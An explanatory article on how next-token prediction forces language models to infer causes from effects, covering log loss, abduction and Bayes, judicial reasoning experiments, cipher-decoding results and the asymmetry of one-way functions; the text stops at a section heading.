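# Inverse inference in text: how language models predict causes from effects

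## What does it mean to predict a cause from its effect in a text?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train most large ones, including those behind chat assistants, mainly to predict what comes next in a text from what came before. People often write down a result before what led to it, so a model that processes their texts from left to right must regularly predict a cause from its effect. Working back from a thing to whatever produced it is called inverse inference, and it can be harder than the forward process that produced the text.

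The medical paper *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018), for example, reports a randomised trial of whether parachutes work. The trial was real but lighthearted, and the BMJ published it in its Christmas issue, which Scientific American says regularly features unconventional scholarship. The abstract comes first, as in nearly all medical papers. Yeh and colleagues screened 92 aircraft passengers, enrolled 23, and compared jumping with a parachute to jumping with an empty backpack.

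In a trial by Yeh and colleagues, people jumped from aircraft wearing either a parachute or a backpack. A reader who stops before the results would expect the backpack group to have done badly, but the rate of death or major injury was 0% in both groups. The reader now has to infer a cause for this effect. Perhaps the backpacks hid something, the figures were made up, or nobody fell very far. A reader who infers that nobody fell far will expect the word "lower" before "altitude" when the abstract describes the aircraft, and a very small number after it. The abstract gives a mean altitude of 0.6 metres for participants, against 9,146 metres for people who were screened but not enrolled, and a mean speed of 0 km/h against 800 km/h. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the participants jumped from small stationary aircraft on the ground.

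By the methods section, the altitude has already been stated and a reader can copy it, but the reader must still infer how the researchers found their subjects. The abstract gives 9,146 metres and 800 km/h, the height and speed of a cruising airliner, so somebody probably approached passengers in mid-flight. According to a summary of the methods on First10EM, an emergency-medicine blog, the researchers did approach people while travelling by air, asked whether they would jump at the aircraft's current speed and height, and eventually turned to their own team, family and friends.

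### Tokens, log loss and where the information sits

A language model faces the same guesses in smaller steps. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe it, tunes the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and a model that works this way is autoregressive. At each step it outputs a conditional probability for every token in its vocabulary, that is, the probability of the token given everything earlier in the text. Multiplying these along the page gives the probability of the whole text:

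$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Log loss measures how good the guesses were. For each token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). If the model gave "lower" a probability of 0.95 and that word occurred, the loss is 0.05 nats. If it gave "lower" and "higher" a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave "lower" only 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The losses add up over a text because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

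The model gets the same score for predicting "lower" whether its computation somehow represented a parked aeroplane, followed phrasing common in abstracts, or reproduced a paper from its training data. The last is a serious possibility here because the parachute trial circulated widely online. It also shows why researchers distinguish information in context, which is in the text the model is now reading, from information in the weights, which is what training has left in the parameters. When the methods section repeats a figure from the abstract, the figure is in context. Floridi and colleagues borrow the example of a prompt about the first person to walk on the Moon. The prompt doesn't name Neil Armstrong, so the name has to come from the weights.

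Most inverse inference uses both facts in the context and facts in the weights. In the parachute abstract, the 0% is in the context, while the general fact that long falls kill people is in the weights. Experiments have to separate the two because the reversal curse, the best-known failure of language models with reversed order, concerns facts in the weights.

### Events, discovery and the page

Calling a text "backwards" is ambiguous because a text has at least three orders. The first is the order of events, in which volunteers boarded an aircraft, jumped and landed. The second is the order in which the author worked things out, which in most trials runs from design to data to conclusion, though Yeh and colleagues probably expected their result from the start. The third is the order of the words on the page, which is the only one an autoregressive model follows as it processes the text.

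The table compares these orders for six kinds of writing. The entries describe typical examples, but practice varies. In many judgments, for instance, the ruling comes at the end.

| Kind of text | Order of events | Order in which someone worked it out | Order on the page | What a predictor has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstract, followed by the paper | Intervention, then effect | Design, data, conclusion | Finding, then full methods | The procedure and conditions behind the finding |
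| Worked answer with the answer first | None; the steps depend on each other logically | Problem, steps, answer | Problem, answer, steps | The answer before any steps, then steps that reach it |
| Court judgment with the ruling first | Conduct, dispute, hearing | Evidence, law, ruling | Ruling, facts, reasons | Facts and grounds that would support the ruling |
| News report in inverted-pyramid form | Background, event, aftermath | Often the event first, then its background | Main facts, then detail and background | What led to the event |
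| Medical case report | Disease, symptoms, tests | Symptoms, tests, diagnosis | Often the diagnosis in the title, then symptoms and tests | Symptoms from the disease; if the title is coy, the disease from the symptoms |
| Detective story | Crime, clues, investigation | Clues, then culprit (the novelist may start from the culprit) | Clues, then culprit | The culprit from the clues |

The "outcome" in a text can be the result of a series of events or the conclusion of an inquiry into them, so its position doesn't determine whether predicting the text requires inverse inference. A diagnosis is the outcome of a doctor's inquiry, but the disease it names is the cause of the symptoms. A case report with the diagnosis in its title reverses the order of discovery but follows the order of events, so predicting the symptoms from the disease is forward reasoning. A detective story keeps the order of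 discovery, presenting the clues, which are effects of the crime, before it reveals the culprit. The reader has to reason from effect to cause even though the answer comes at the end, which is why the genre turns up in arguments about how much understanding prediction requires.

The structured abstract is also a mixed case. Within the abstract, the design usually comes before the result, but the abstract gives the result before the body of the paper. The parachute abstract is unusual because the decisive cause, the altitude, comes after the result even within the abstract.

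### Why writers put the result first

Leading with the result is now a convention in news, but before the end of the nineteenth century reporters almost always told a story from beginning to end, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2003). William Howard Russell's 1854 report on the Battle of Balaklava, for example, reached the disastrous cavalry charge only at the end. The telegraph made long reports expensive to send, with one early tariff set at a penny a character. The inverted pyramid, which puts the most important facts first and the rest in declining order of importance, developed alongside the telegraph.

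Poynter leans towards the historian David Mindich, who dates the form to the coverage of Lincoln's assassination in 1865, though others dispute the date. It rejects the popular story that reporters in the American Civil War adopted the form in case the telegraph wires were cut, because historians who went through leading papers of the war found many reports in the old chronological style. *A Century of Journalism History as Challenge* mentions a demand for faster reading as another possible explanation, besides the telegraph. The form outlived the telegraph for practical reasons. Ohio State University's *News Writing Basics* teaches students that readers can decide early whether to go on and editors can shorten a story from the bottom. An abstract also lets readers of a scientific paper decide early whether to go on.

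Birkner and Keute (2026), in *Is Digitization Turning the Inverted Pyramid Upside Down?*, applied automated content analysis to German news articles published between 1924 and 2024. They found that the inverted pyramid was stable throughout the twentieth century but has been under pressure since news moved online. They checked whether openings answered the questions what, who, when and where, but did not code for why and how. Their result is therefore good evidence that the main facts come early, but it does not show that the causes come late.

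News supplies a lot of text that states the outcome before the cause, but some of it does the reverse, because the inverted pyramid ranks facts by importance and the cause is sometimes the more important fact. In the telegram that editors printed after the attack on Lincoln, Mindich's supposed first example of the form, the assassin's shot appears in the opening sentence and the mortal wound two paragraphs later.

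### Abduction and the best explanation

More than a century ago, the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction" for this kind of guessing. In a manuscript that FromThePage has transcribed, he applied it to the reasoning by which we form a hypothesis when a surprising fact upsets our habits of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out his schema. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a certain hypothesis, A, were true, C would be "a matter of course". We therefore have some grounds, but only some, for suspecting A. In the parachute trial, C is the survival of everyone with an empty backpack, and A is that the aircraft was parked.

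Peirce's schema can support two theories that contradict each other. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a flame going out in a vacuum. This would be a matter of course if burning consumed oxygen, and equally if burning released a substance, phlogiston, that needed air to receive it. Harry Frankfurt raised a different difficulty in 1958. Peirce held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, but A already appears in the schema's second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began.

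Gilbert Harman's inference to the best explanation, introduced in a 1965 paper, is a way to choose among rival explanations. As Dellsén quotes him, Harman held that we infer that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. He gave only a loose list of what makes a hypothesis better: being simpler, being more plausible, explaining more and being less ad hoc. By these standards, the hypothesis that the aircraft was parked does well against fabricated data or trick backpacks, because it also explains why 23 people agreed to jump.

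Harman did not say where the competing hypotheses come from. Peter Lipton later split the process into generating a limited set of candidates and then choosing among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to sort research on language models, because in some experiments the model writes an explanation and in others it only picks one from a list. Either step can fail on its own, and even perfect judgment in choosing will lead to a wrong answer if the true explanation is not on the list. Bas van Fraassen summed up this objection as "the best of a bad lot".

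Floridi and colleagues deny that language models infer causes from effects. They argue that a model produces text from learned associations and cannot check a candidate explanation against the world. On their account, its output looks like abduction because it learned from human writing, which is full of explanations. This claim is about how a model works. It leaves open what predicting a text requires, because a predictor can predict a passage only to the extent that it has narrowed down the cause, by whatever means.

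### How the two relate to a posterior

Bayes's theorem puts numbers on the narrowing down. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E)=\frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

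Peirce's schema fits the formula rather well. A surprising fact has a low $P(E)$, and a hypothesis that makes it a matter of course has a likelihood near 1, so the evidence multiplies the hypothesis's probability by roughly $1/P(E)$. If $P(E)$ is 0.001, a probability of 0.0005 rises to about 0.5, but a probability of 0.000001 rises to only about 0.001. The increase is a reason to suspect the hypothesis, as Peirce claimed, but is far from enough reason to believe it.

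The formula takes the candidate hypotheses and their priors as given, so it doesn't cover how hypotheses are generated. It does cover selecting among them, but philosophers disagree about how choosing the best explanation relates to it. On the simplest view, the best explanation is the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Lipton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) reports, thought that Bayesians should use explanatory considerations to set priors and, where needed, likelihoods. Van Fraassen rejected a rule that adds a bonus to the posterior of the best explanation, because someone who follows it can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Igor Douven defends rules of that kind because they may be quicker to give the true hypothesis a high probability. Dellsén sees inference to the best explanation as a shortcut by which limited reasoners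 approximate Bayesian reasoning.

Harman's rule ends in accepting one hypothesis, whereas a posterior keeps a probability for each. Next-token prediction is scored by log loss, which favours the posterior. Suppose the evidence leaves two possible causes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each cause would produce a different next token. A predictor that gives the two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 loses 0.67 nats on average. A predictor that accepts the more probable cause and gives its token 0.99 and the other 0.01 loses 0.01 nats when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.85. Reporting 0.6 and 0.4 gives the lowest possible average here because expected log loss is lowest when the reported probabilities match the true ones.

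## What does a text that gives the outcome first reward a model for inferring?

Because log loss favours the posterior, the ideal prediction of what follows a stated outcome is an average over the explanations the text might go on to give. If $E$ is the outcome, $h$ one of those explanations and $x$ the words that come next, then

$$p(x \mid E)=\sum_h p(x \mid h,E)\,P(h \mid E)$$

Each term is the probability of those words under one explanation, multiplied by that explanation's posterior probability. No model can achieve a lower average loss than this prediction.

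To find out what the outcome is worth, compare an ideal predictor that has read it with one that hasn't. If the explanation turns out to be $h$, the first loses $-\ln P(h \mid E)$ and the second loses $-\ln P(h)$. The difference, $\ln\,[P(h \mid E)/P(h)]$, is the saving from reading the outcome. It can be negative for a particular text. Its average over all outcomes and explanations, weighted by how often they occur together, cannot:

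$$I(H;E)=\sum_{h,e} P(h,e)\,\ln\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}$$

This average is the mutual information between outcome and explanation, and it is zero only if the two are independent. *On Experiments* (2025) derives it as the drop in entropy, the average log loss of an ideal predictor, when the predictor is given the evidence. The result is specific to log loss. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) shows that only mutual information, up to a constant factor, can measure how useful a hint is for predicting data if processing the data must never make the hint more useful.

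### Three study designs

Suppose an abstract reports that patients improved greatly, and the methods section then describes one of three study designs. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, a before-and-after study compares the same patients at two times, and an observational study records what happened without assigning treatments. The numbers in this example are invented.

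| Design | Probability before the result | Chance of yielding this result | Posterior | Loss without the result (nats) | Loss with the result (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| Before-and-after | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Observational | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.61 | 2.80 |

The overall chance of the result is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.33, and dividing each product by 0.33 gives the posteriors. If the design given in the methods section is "before-and-after", reading the result first reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.28 nats. If it is "randomised", the loss rises from 1.20 to 1.70 nats, even though the predictor's reasoning was correct. Across all texts with this result, the average loss is 0.84 nats for a predictor that ignores the result and 0.69 for one that uses it, an expected reduction of about 0.15 nats. The opposite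 result, that patients did not improve much, reduces the expected loss by only about 0.03 nats because its probability is more similar across the three designs. Weighting the two reductions by the chances of the two results gives a mutual information of about 0.07 nats.

The methods section may never name the design. Suppose that every randomised trial mentions a control group, no before-and-after study does, and half of observational studies do. The ideal prediction then gives "control group" a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.40 without the result. If the phrase appears, the probability of a randomised trial rises from 0.18 to 0.86, and the model should adjust its predictions for the words that follow. Inference from the outcome is therefore spread over many tokens, but this doesn't make it more valuable. As long as the result affects the wording only through the design, using it can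 reduce the total loss by no more than 0.15 nats on average in texts with this result, however long the methods section is.

The model gets a small reward for fairly sophisticated reasoning. It has to have learned that before-and-after studies often show large improvements, partly because many patients get better anyway.

### Genre, publication and the author's story

A model predicts texts, so the relevant probabilities are those among studies that were written up and published, which may differ from those among all studies carried out. Suppose the table describes all studies carried out, and journals publish every randomised trial with this result but only half of the before-and-after studies and a quarter of the observational ones. Among published papers with the result, the posterior probability of a randomised trial rises from 0.18 to 0.32 and that of a before-and-after study falls from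 0.76 to 0.66. A model that has learned which studies journals tend to publish will predict the methods section better than one that has learned only how studies turn out.

Publication bias distorts the inference from result to design only where editors or authors treat designs differently. If journals picked studies by their results alone, selection would change how often each result appeared in print, but the posterior probabilities of the designs given this result would stay at 0.18, 0.76 and 0.06.

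Genre matters in a similar way. A press release about the same study may never mention the design, while a medical journal will probably require it in the abstract, so a model must distinguish the two genres to predict the text well.

In a before-and-after study, the authors usually credit the treatment for the improvement. Suppose that in half of such studies the patients would have recovered anyway, but nine authors in ten credit the treatment regardless. A model that gives "the treatment worked" a probability of 0.5, in line with the facts, has an average log loss of 0.69 nats when it predicts the authors' claim. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 nats. Log loss therefore rewards a model for predicting the authors' mistake in this passage.

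Mutual information makes the distinction between the true cause and the written explanation more precise. If authors know the true cause and base their explanation only on it, the outcome can't carry more information about the explanation than about the cause. This is the data processing inequality, which *On Experiments* also derives. But if authors write an explanation to fit the outcome, this limit no longer applies. A reader may then be able to predict the written explanation very well from the outcome while learning almost nothing about the cause.

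### When a judge writes the reasons after deciding

Court judgments are a good test case because experimenters can vary what a judge sees and then read the judge's reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the judges' rates of affirming the lower court's ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Surveyed law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

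A model trained on judgments like these, with the ruling at the top, should predict that the reasons will discuss precedent. If it correctly inferred that sympathy for the defendant swung the decision, and therefore predicted that the judge would write about sympathy, its loss would go up.

Inferring the true cause can still help a model predict other parts of the same document. Suppose sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants were equally common, and judges affirmed 85% of rulings against unsympathetic defendants and 40% of those against sympathetic ones (the rates are invented). A model that reads "affirmed" before the facts of the case should then assign a probability of 0.68 to the defendant being unsympathetic. So a model can be rewarded for learning how judges really decide when it predicts the facts, and for learning how they justify their decisions when it predicts the reasons, and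 it would predict best if it learned both and kept them separate.

How common this gap is in real judgments is unclear, since the experiment had only 31 judges and a single case. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) reports a much larger study of 299 judges in seven countries, which again found that precedent had a barely detectable effect, smaller than that of irrelevant attributes of the defendant. Written reasons differed between countries, which is another genre difference for a predictor to account for. But in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy had an effect, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sympathy therefore looks less dependable as the hidden cause than the first experiment suggested. Writing reasons may also shape the decision itself. Katz and Zamir point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*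 that the duty to write reasons is supposed to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the same experiment as the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the judges' results. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner later suggested that this is because AI systems learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions and have no access to the motives behind the decisions.

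His explanation fits the argument about log loss, but the experiment doesn't establish it. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 law students who took the same test also followed the law and ignored sympathy. They too had presumably read a lot of opinions, but they may have been doing what their teachers would want. A chat model trained to be helpful and fair could likewise have been doing what its developers would want. Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to decide the case, and a model could be good at predicting what real judges do and still follow the rules when asked to act as one.

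### Ciphers and the weight of the prior

In the examples so far, both the prior and the likelihood are uncertain. Simple ciphers make it possible to separate the two, because the coded message determines the original. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding it is inverse inference with a single right answer, so an ideal predictor would not need to use the prior plausibility of that answer.

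In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded rot-13 with 51% accuracy when the original was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They tested the June 2023 version of the model, so the figures are dated, but the explanation still matters. By Bayes's theorem, the best answer is the one with the highest product of likelihood and prior. If the model's likelihoods were exact, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero and the prior would make no difference. When the model is slightly unsure of its decoding, some wrong answers have a likelihood above zero, so the prior can affect which answer it gives.

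In one test sentence, names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter. If the model assigned the coded text a probability 99 times higher given "chanted" than given "changed", but gave the sentence with "changed" a prior probability 1,000 times higher, the posterior odds would favour "changed" by about ten to one. When McCoy and colleagues altered one word of a probable sentence in this way, GPT-4 restored the probable version more often than it decoded the altered one correctly.

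Their encoding results make the role of the prior even clearer. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started. GPT-4 scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones when encoding. It was about equally bad at encoding and decoding improbable sentences, but much better at decoding probable ones, where the answer is ordinary English, than at encoding them, where the answer is gibberish. Most of its apparent skill at inverting the cipher therefore seems to have come from guessing likely English.

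GPT-4 also did far worse with unfamiliar shifts. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones in web text, and under 3% on all the others. A model will answer from its prior when its likelihoods carry almost no information, and GPT-4's wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations. For one message with a shift of 10, it gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, though the original was about a doctor of humanities who founded a university.

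Training would reward this behaviour, since most coded messages on the web presumably hide ordinary sentences. A model that can't reliably decode them lowers its average loss by favouring ordinary sentences. The same bias should appear wherever a model infers an explanation from an outcome. The model will do well when the explanation is typical and badly when it is rare, such as the aircraft being parked on the ground in a parachute trial.

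Models do much better when they write out their working before they answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models decode shift ciphers one letter at a time, which helped but left them far from perfect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), from the same group as the GPT-4 results, tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason in steps. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable originals to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. The model also tended to use more tokens on improbable messages, which suggests they were harder for it to decode.

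*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested later models on all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 79.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 98.4% at its highest effort setting, so the weakness with rare shifts had largely gone in that model. The test could not measure whether o3-mini was still pulled towards probable answers, because every message was a single seven-letter word from the most probable of five groups.

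Longer messages were still difficult in 2025. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decode a new passage with every character correct. On rot-13, o1 decoded 59.9% of passages correctly, DeepSeek-R1 73.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.2%. The test is strict because the passages average 134 characters, and a model that got each character right 99% of the time would decode only about a quarter of passages of that length perfectly. The passages also include details such as passport numbers, which a model can't infer from its knowledge of English.

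The prior is most visible when the model has to work out both the cipher and the language. *Rashid* (2026) scrambled texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French by swapping each letter for another, then asked a model to identify the language and translate the text into English. The model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. When the script wasn't Latin, it claimed that the cipher mapped English words or letters onto the foreign script. Even when it was given word meanings and example translations, its translations scored an average of 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct English, compared with 61 for the unscrambled texts. English is a sensible first guess for an unknown cipher, but the model didn't revise that guess despite evidence against it in the scrambled text, such as letter frequencies.

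## If both orders carry the same information, why can one be harder to predict?

A shift cipher is as easy to undo as to apply, but many other processes are much harder to run in reverse. Information theory takes no account of this difference. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two parts of a text, such as a cause and its effect. Write $H(X)$ for the entropy of $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ for an ideal predictor's average log loss on $Y$ once it has read $X$. The chain rule is

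$$H(X)+H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)+H(X\mid Y)$$

Both $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ equal the probability of the pair $(x, y)$, so an ideal predictor's total loss is the same in either order, for every text as well as on average. Putting the effect before the cause changes only how that loss is divided between the two parts.

The same is true token by token. A backward model is trained on text with its tokens in reverse order, so it predicts each token from the ones that come after it in the original text. Multiplying its probabilities also gives a probability for the whole text.

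### Eighty-one multiplications

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 expressions of the form A×B=CD, where A and B are digits from 1 to 9 and CD is their product, with a leading zero if necessary. All 81 are equally likely. An ideal forward predictor has a one-in-nine chance of guessing A, and the same for B, so its loss on each is ln 9, about 2.20 nats. A and B determine the product, so predicting it adds no loss, and the total is 4.39 nats.

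Read from the end, 3×4=12 has the same total, but most of the loss falls on the product:

| Token, reading backwards | Expressions possible before it | Expressions possible after it | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 12 | ln(81/12) = 1.91 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | ln(12/4) = 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | ln(4/1) = 1.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 81 expressions have a product ending in 2. Four of those (2×6, 6×2, 3×4 and 4×3) have 1 as the tens digit, and of these only 3×4 has 4 as its second factor. The losses add up to ln 81 because the intermediate counts cancel, as they do for every other expression. For 7×7=49, the backward predictor's entire loss of 4.39 nats comes from predicting the product. No other pair of digits gives 49, so it then predicts both factors with no further loss.

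Factorising is free here because the chain rule counts only the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited calculation. With 81 expressions this hardly matters, since a real model could memorise them all. In general, though, a trained model's expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of texts and $Q$ is the model's. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from getting the probabilities wrong. The entropy $H(P)$ is the same in both orders, so a backward model with a higher total loss than a forward one must have approximated the true distribution less well.

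Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, goes further and predicts from this symmetry that training on a body of text and training on its reversal will produce indistinguishable learning curves. He is right that the entropy is the same, but his proof reverses both the text and the mask that hides later tokens from the model. These two changes cancel out, so the model still predicts the tokens in their original order. The proof therefore doesn't cover a true backward model, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found small, consistent differences between the two directions in natural language.

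### Functions that are hard to undo

Multiplying two large primes is the standard example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, experts believe, impractical to invert. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught at school takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The product determines the two primes, so it carries the same information as they do. But finding them by trying one possible factor after another would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but none that is practical on an ordinary computer for numbers this large.

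Hash functions are also meant to be one-way. One of them, SHA-256, turns any file into a 256-bit string called a hash, which websites publish so people can check their downloads. Computing a file's hash is quick, but nobody knows a much better way to find a file with a given hash than to keep trying files. There are more long files than hashes, so many files must share a hash, and cryptographers count finding any one of them as a success.

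Suppose a page lists a random 128-bit password and its 256-bit hash. An ideal predictor loses 88.7 nats (128 × ln 2) in either order, because each almost certainly determines the other. A predictor that can compute hashes but not undo them also loses 88.7 nats if the password comes first. If the hash comes first, it looks like random bits, so the predictor loses 177.4 nats on the hash and another 88.7 on the password, for a total of 266. The order would matter much less if the password were an ordinary English word, since a program could hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match.

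A left-to-right language model has to predict in the hard direction whenever a text gives the output before the inputs, as in a list of factorisations with entries like 437 = 19 × 23.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the formal definition of a one-way function from cryptography. Some program must compute the function $f$ in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$. And for a random input $x$, any polynomial-time program given $f(x)$ must have only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces it. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Nobody has proved that any function meets this definition. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

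### Primes and their products

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of order using 100 million strings, each made of two primes below 100,000 and their product. Each string contains the smaller prime, $p$, the larger prime, $q$, and then the product's digits in reverse. Leading zeros keep the lengths fixed, so if primes were padded to four digits, 19 × 23 = 437 would become 0019 × 0023 followed by 73400000. They trained a forward and a backward model, both the size of GPT-2 Medium (about 405 million parameters).

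There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, which make about 46 million pairs, so the entropy of a string is the logarithm of 46 million, or 17.64 nats. The table compares this limit with the losses of the two models. Its rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Smaller prime $p$ | Larger prime $q$ | Product | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal forward predictor | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
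| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.20 |
| Ideal backward predictor | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 29.99 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the backward total as 30.2 nats, although the separate losses they report add up to 29.99. With either total, the backward model's loss exceeds the limit by more than 12 nats, while the forward model's loss exceeds it by less than 5.

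The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible but had learned to multiply them only roughly. Its loss on the product was 4.55 nats, equivalent to guessing among about 95 equally likely numbers.

The backward model learned only 0.57 nats about $q$ from the product. The entropy of $q$ is 8.98 nats without the product, and the model's loss on $q$ with the product was 8.41 nats. The model probably made this gain without any factoring. A product close to 10 billion must have a larger factor close to 100,000, and if primes were spread evenly, the size of the product alone would provide about 0.58 nats of information about $q$ on average. Once the model had both the product and $q$, its loss on $p$ was only 0.02 nats, so it had learned something equivalent to division.

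The model also lost 3.92 nats more than necessary on the product itself, because it couldn't distinguish products of two such primes from other numbers. A predictor based only on how large these products tend to be, and on the fact that nearly all of them end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, would lose about 21.7 nats, close to the model's 21.56.

The experiment shows what two particular models learned, but it doesn't show that the task is infeasible. An ordinary program can factor any of these products by trying fewer than 10,000 primes. The 100 million strings must also contain many repeats, because there are only 46 million possible pairs, so either model could in principle have lowered its loss by memorising. For much larger primes, Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a model of reasonable size probably can't predict the factors at all, however long it trains, because a model that could would be an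 efficient factoring method. Their argument depends on the belief that no such method exists.

### Entropy for a predictor with limited time

Ordinary entropy gives both orders of the prime strings 17.64 nats, so it cannot express what went wrong for the backward model. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on how much computation the predictor can do. They consider every program $P$ that can, within a time limit $T$, calculate the probability it assigns to any given data and also generate random samples with those probabilities. From these they choose the program that minimises the sum of its own length $|P|$ and its expected log loss, both in bits:

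$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^\star|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^\star(X)}\right]$$

The second quantity, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the unpredictability left for the best predictor that runs within the time limit. The length of that predictor, $S_T$, is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the predictor has extracted from the data. If length didn't count, a predictor could reduce its loss by storing a huge table of answers.

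A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program that gives every string the same probability is already the best predictor. An alternating string of 0s and 1s has little of either. These measures differ from ordinary entropy for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns 128 random bits into a million, the output has at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy, but an efficient predictor can do hardly better than it would on a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that long enough outputs of generators that meet the cryptographic definition have close to the maximum time-bounded entropy and roughly constant epiplexity.

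Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. This area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, and small if the loss never falls or drops immediately to its final value. A more rigorous method measures how far a student model is from its teacher at each step of training. It typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

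Finzi and colleagues tried the second method on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, the same rule, one of 256 possible rules, sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Their results differed across three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15 they soon predicted the row almost perfectly, so the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30 their predictions never became better than chance. Under rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly throughout training, which indicates a lot of epiplexity as well as some entropy.

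### A theorem about one-way permutations

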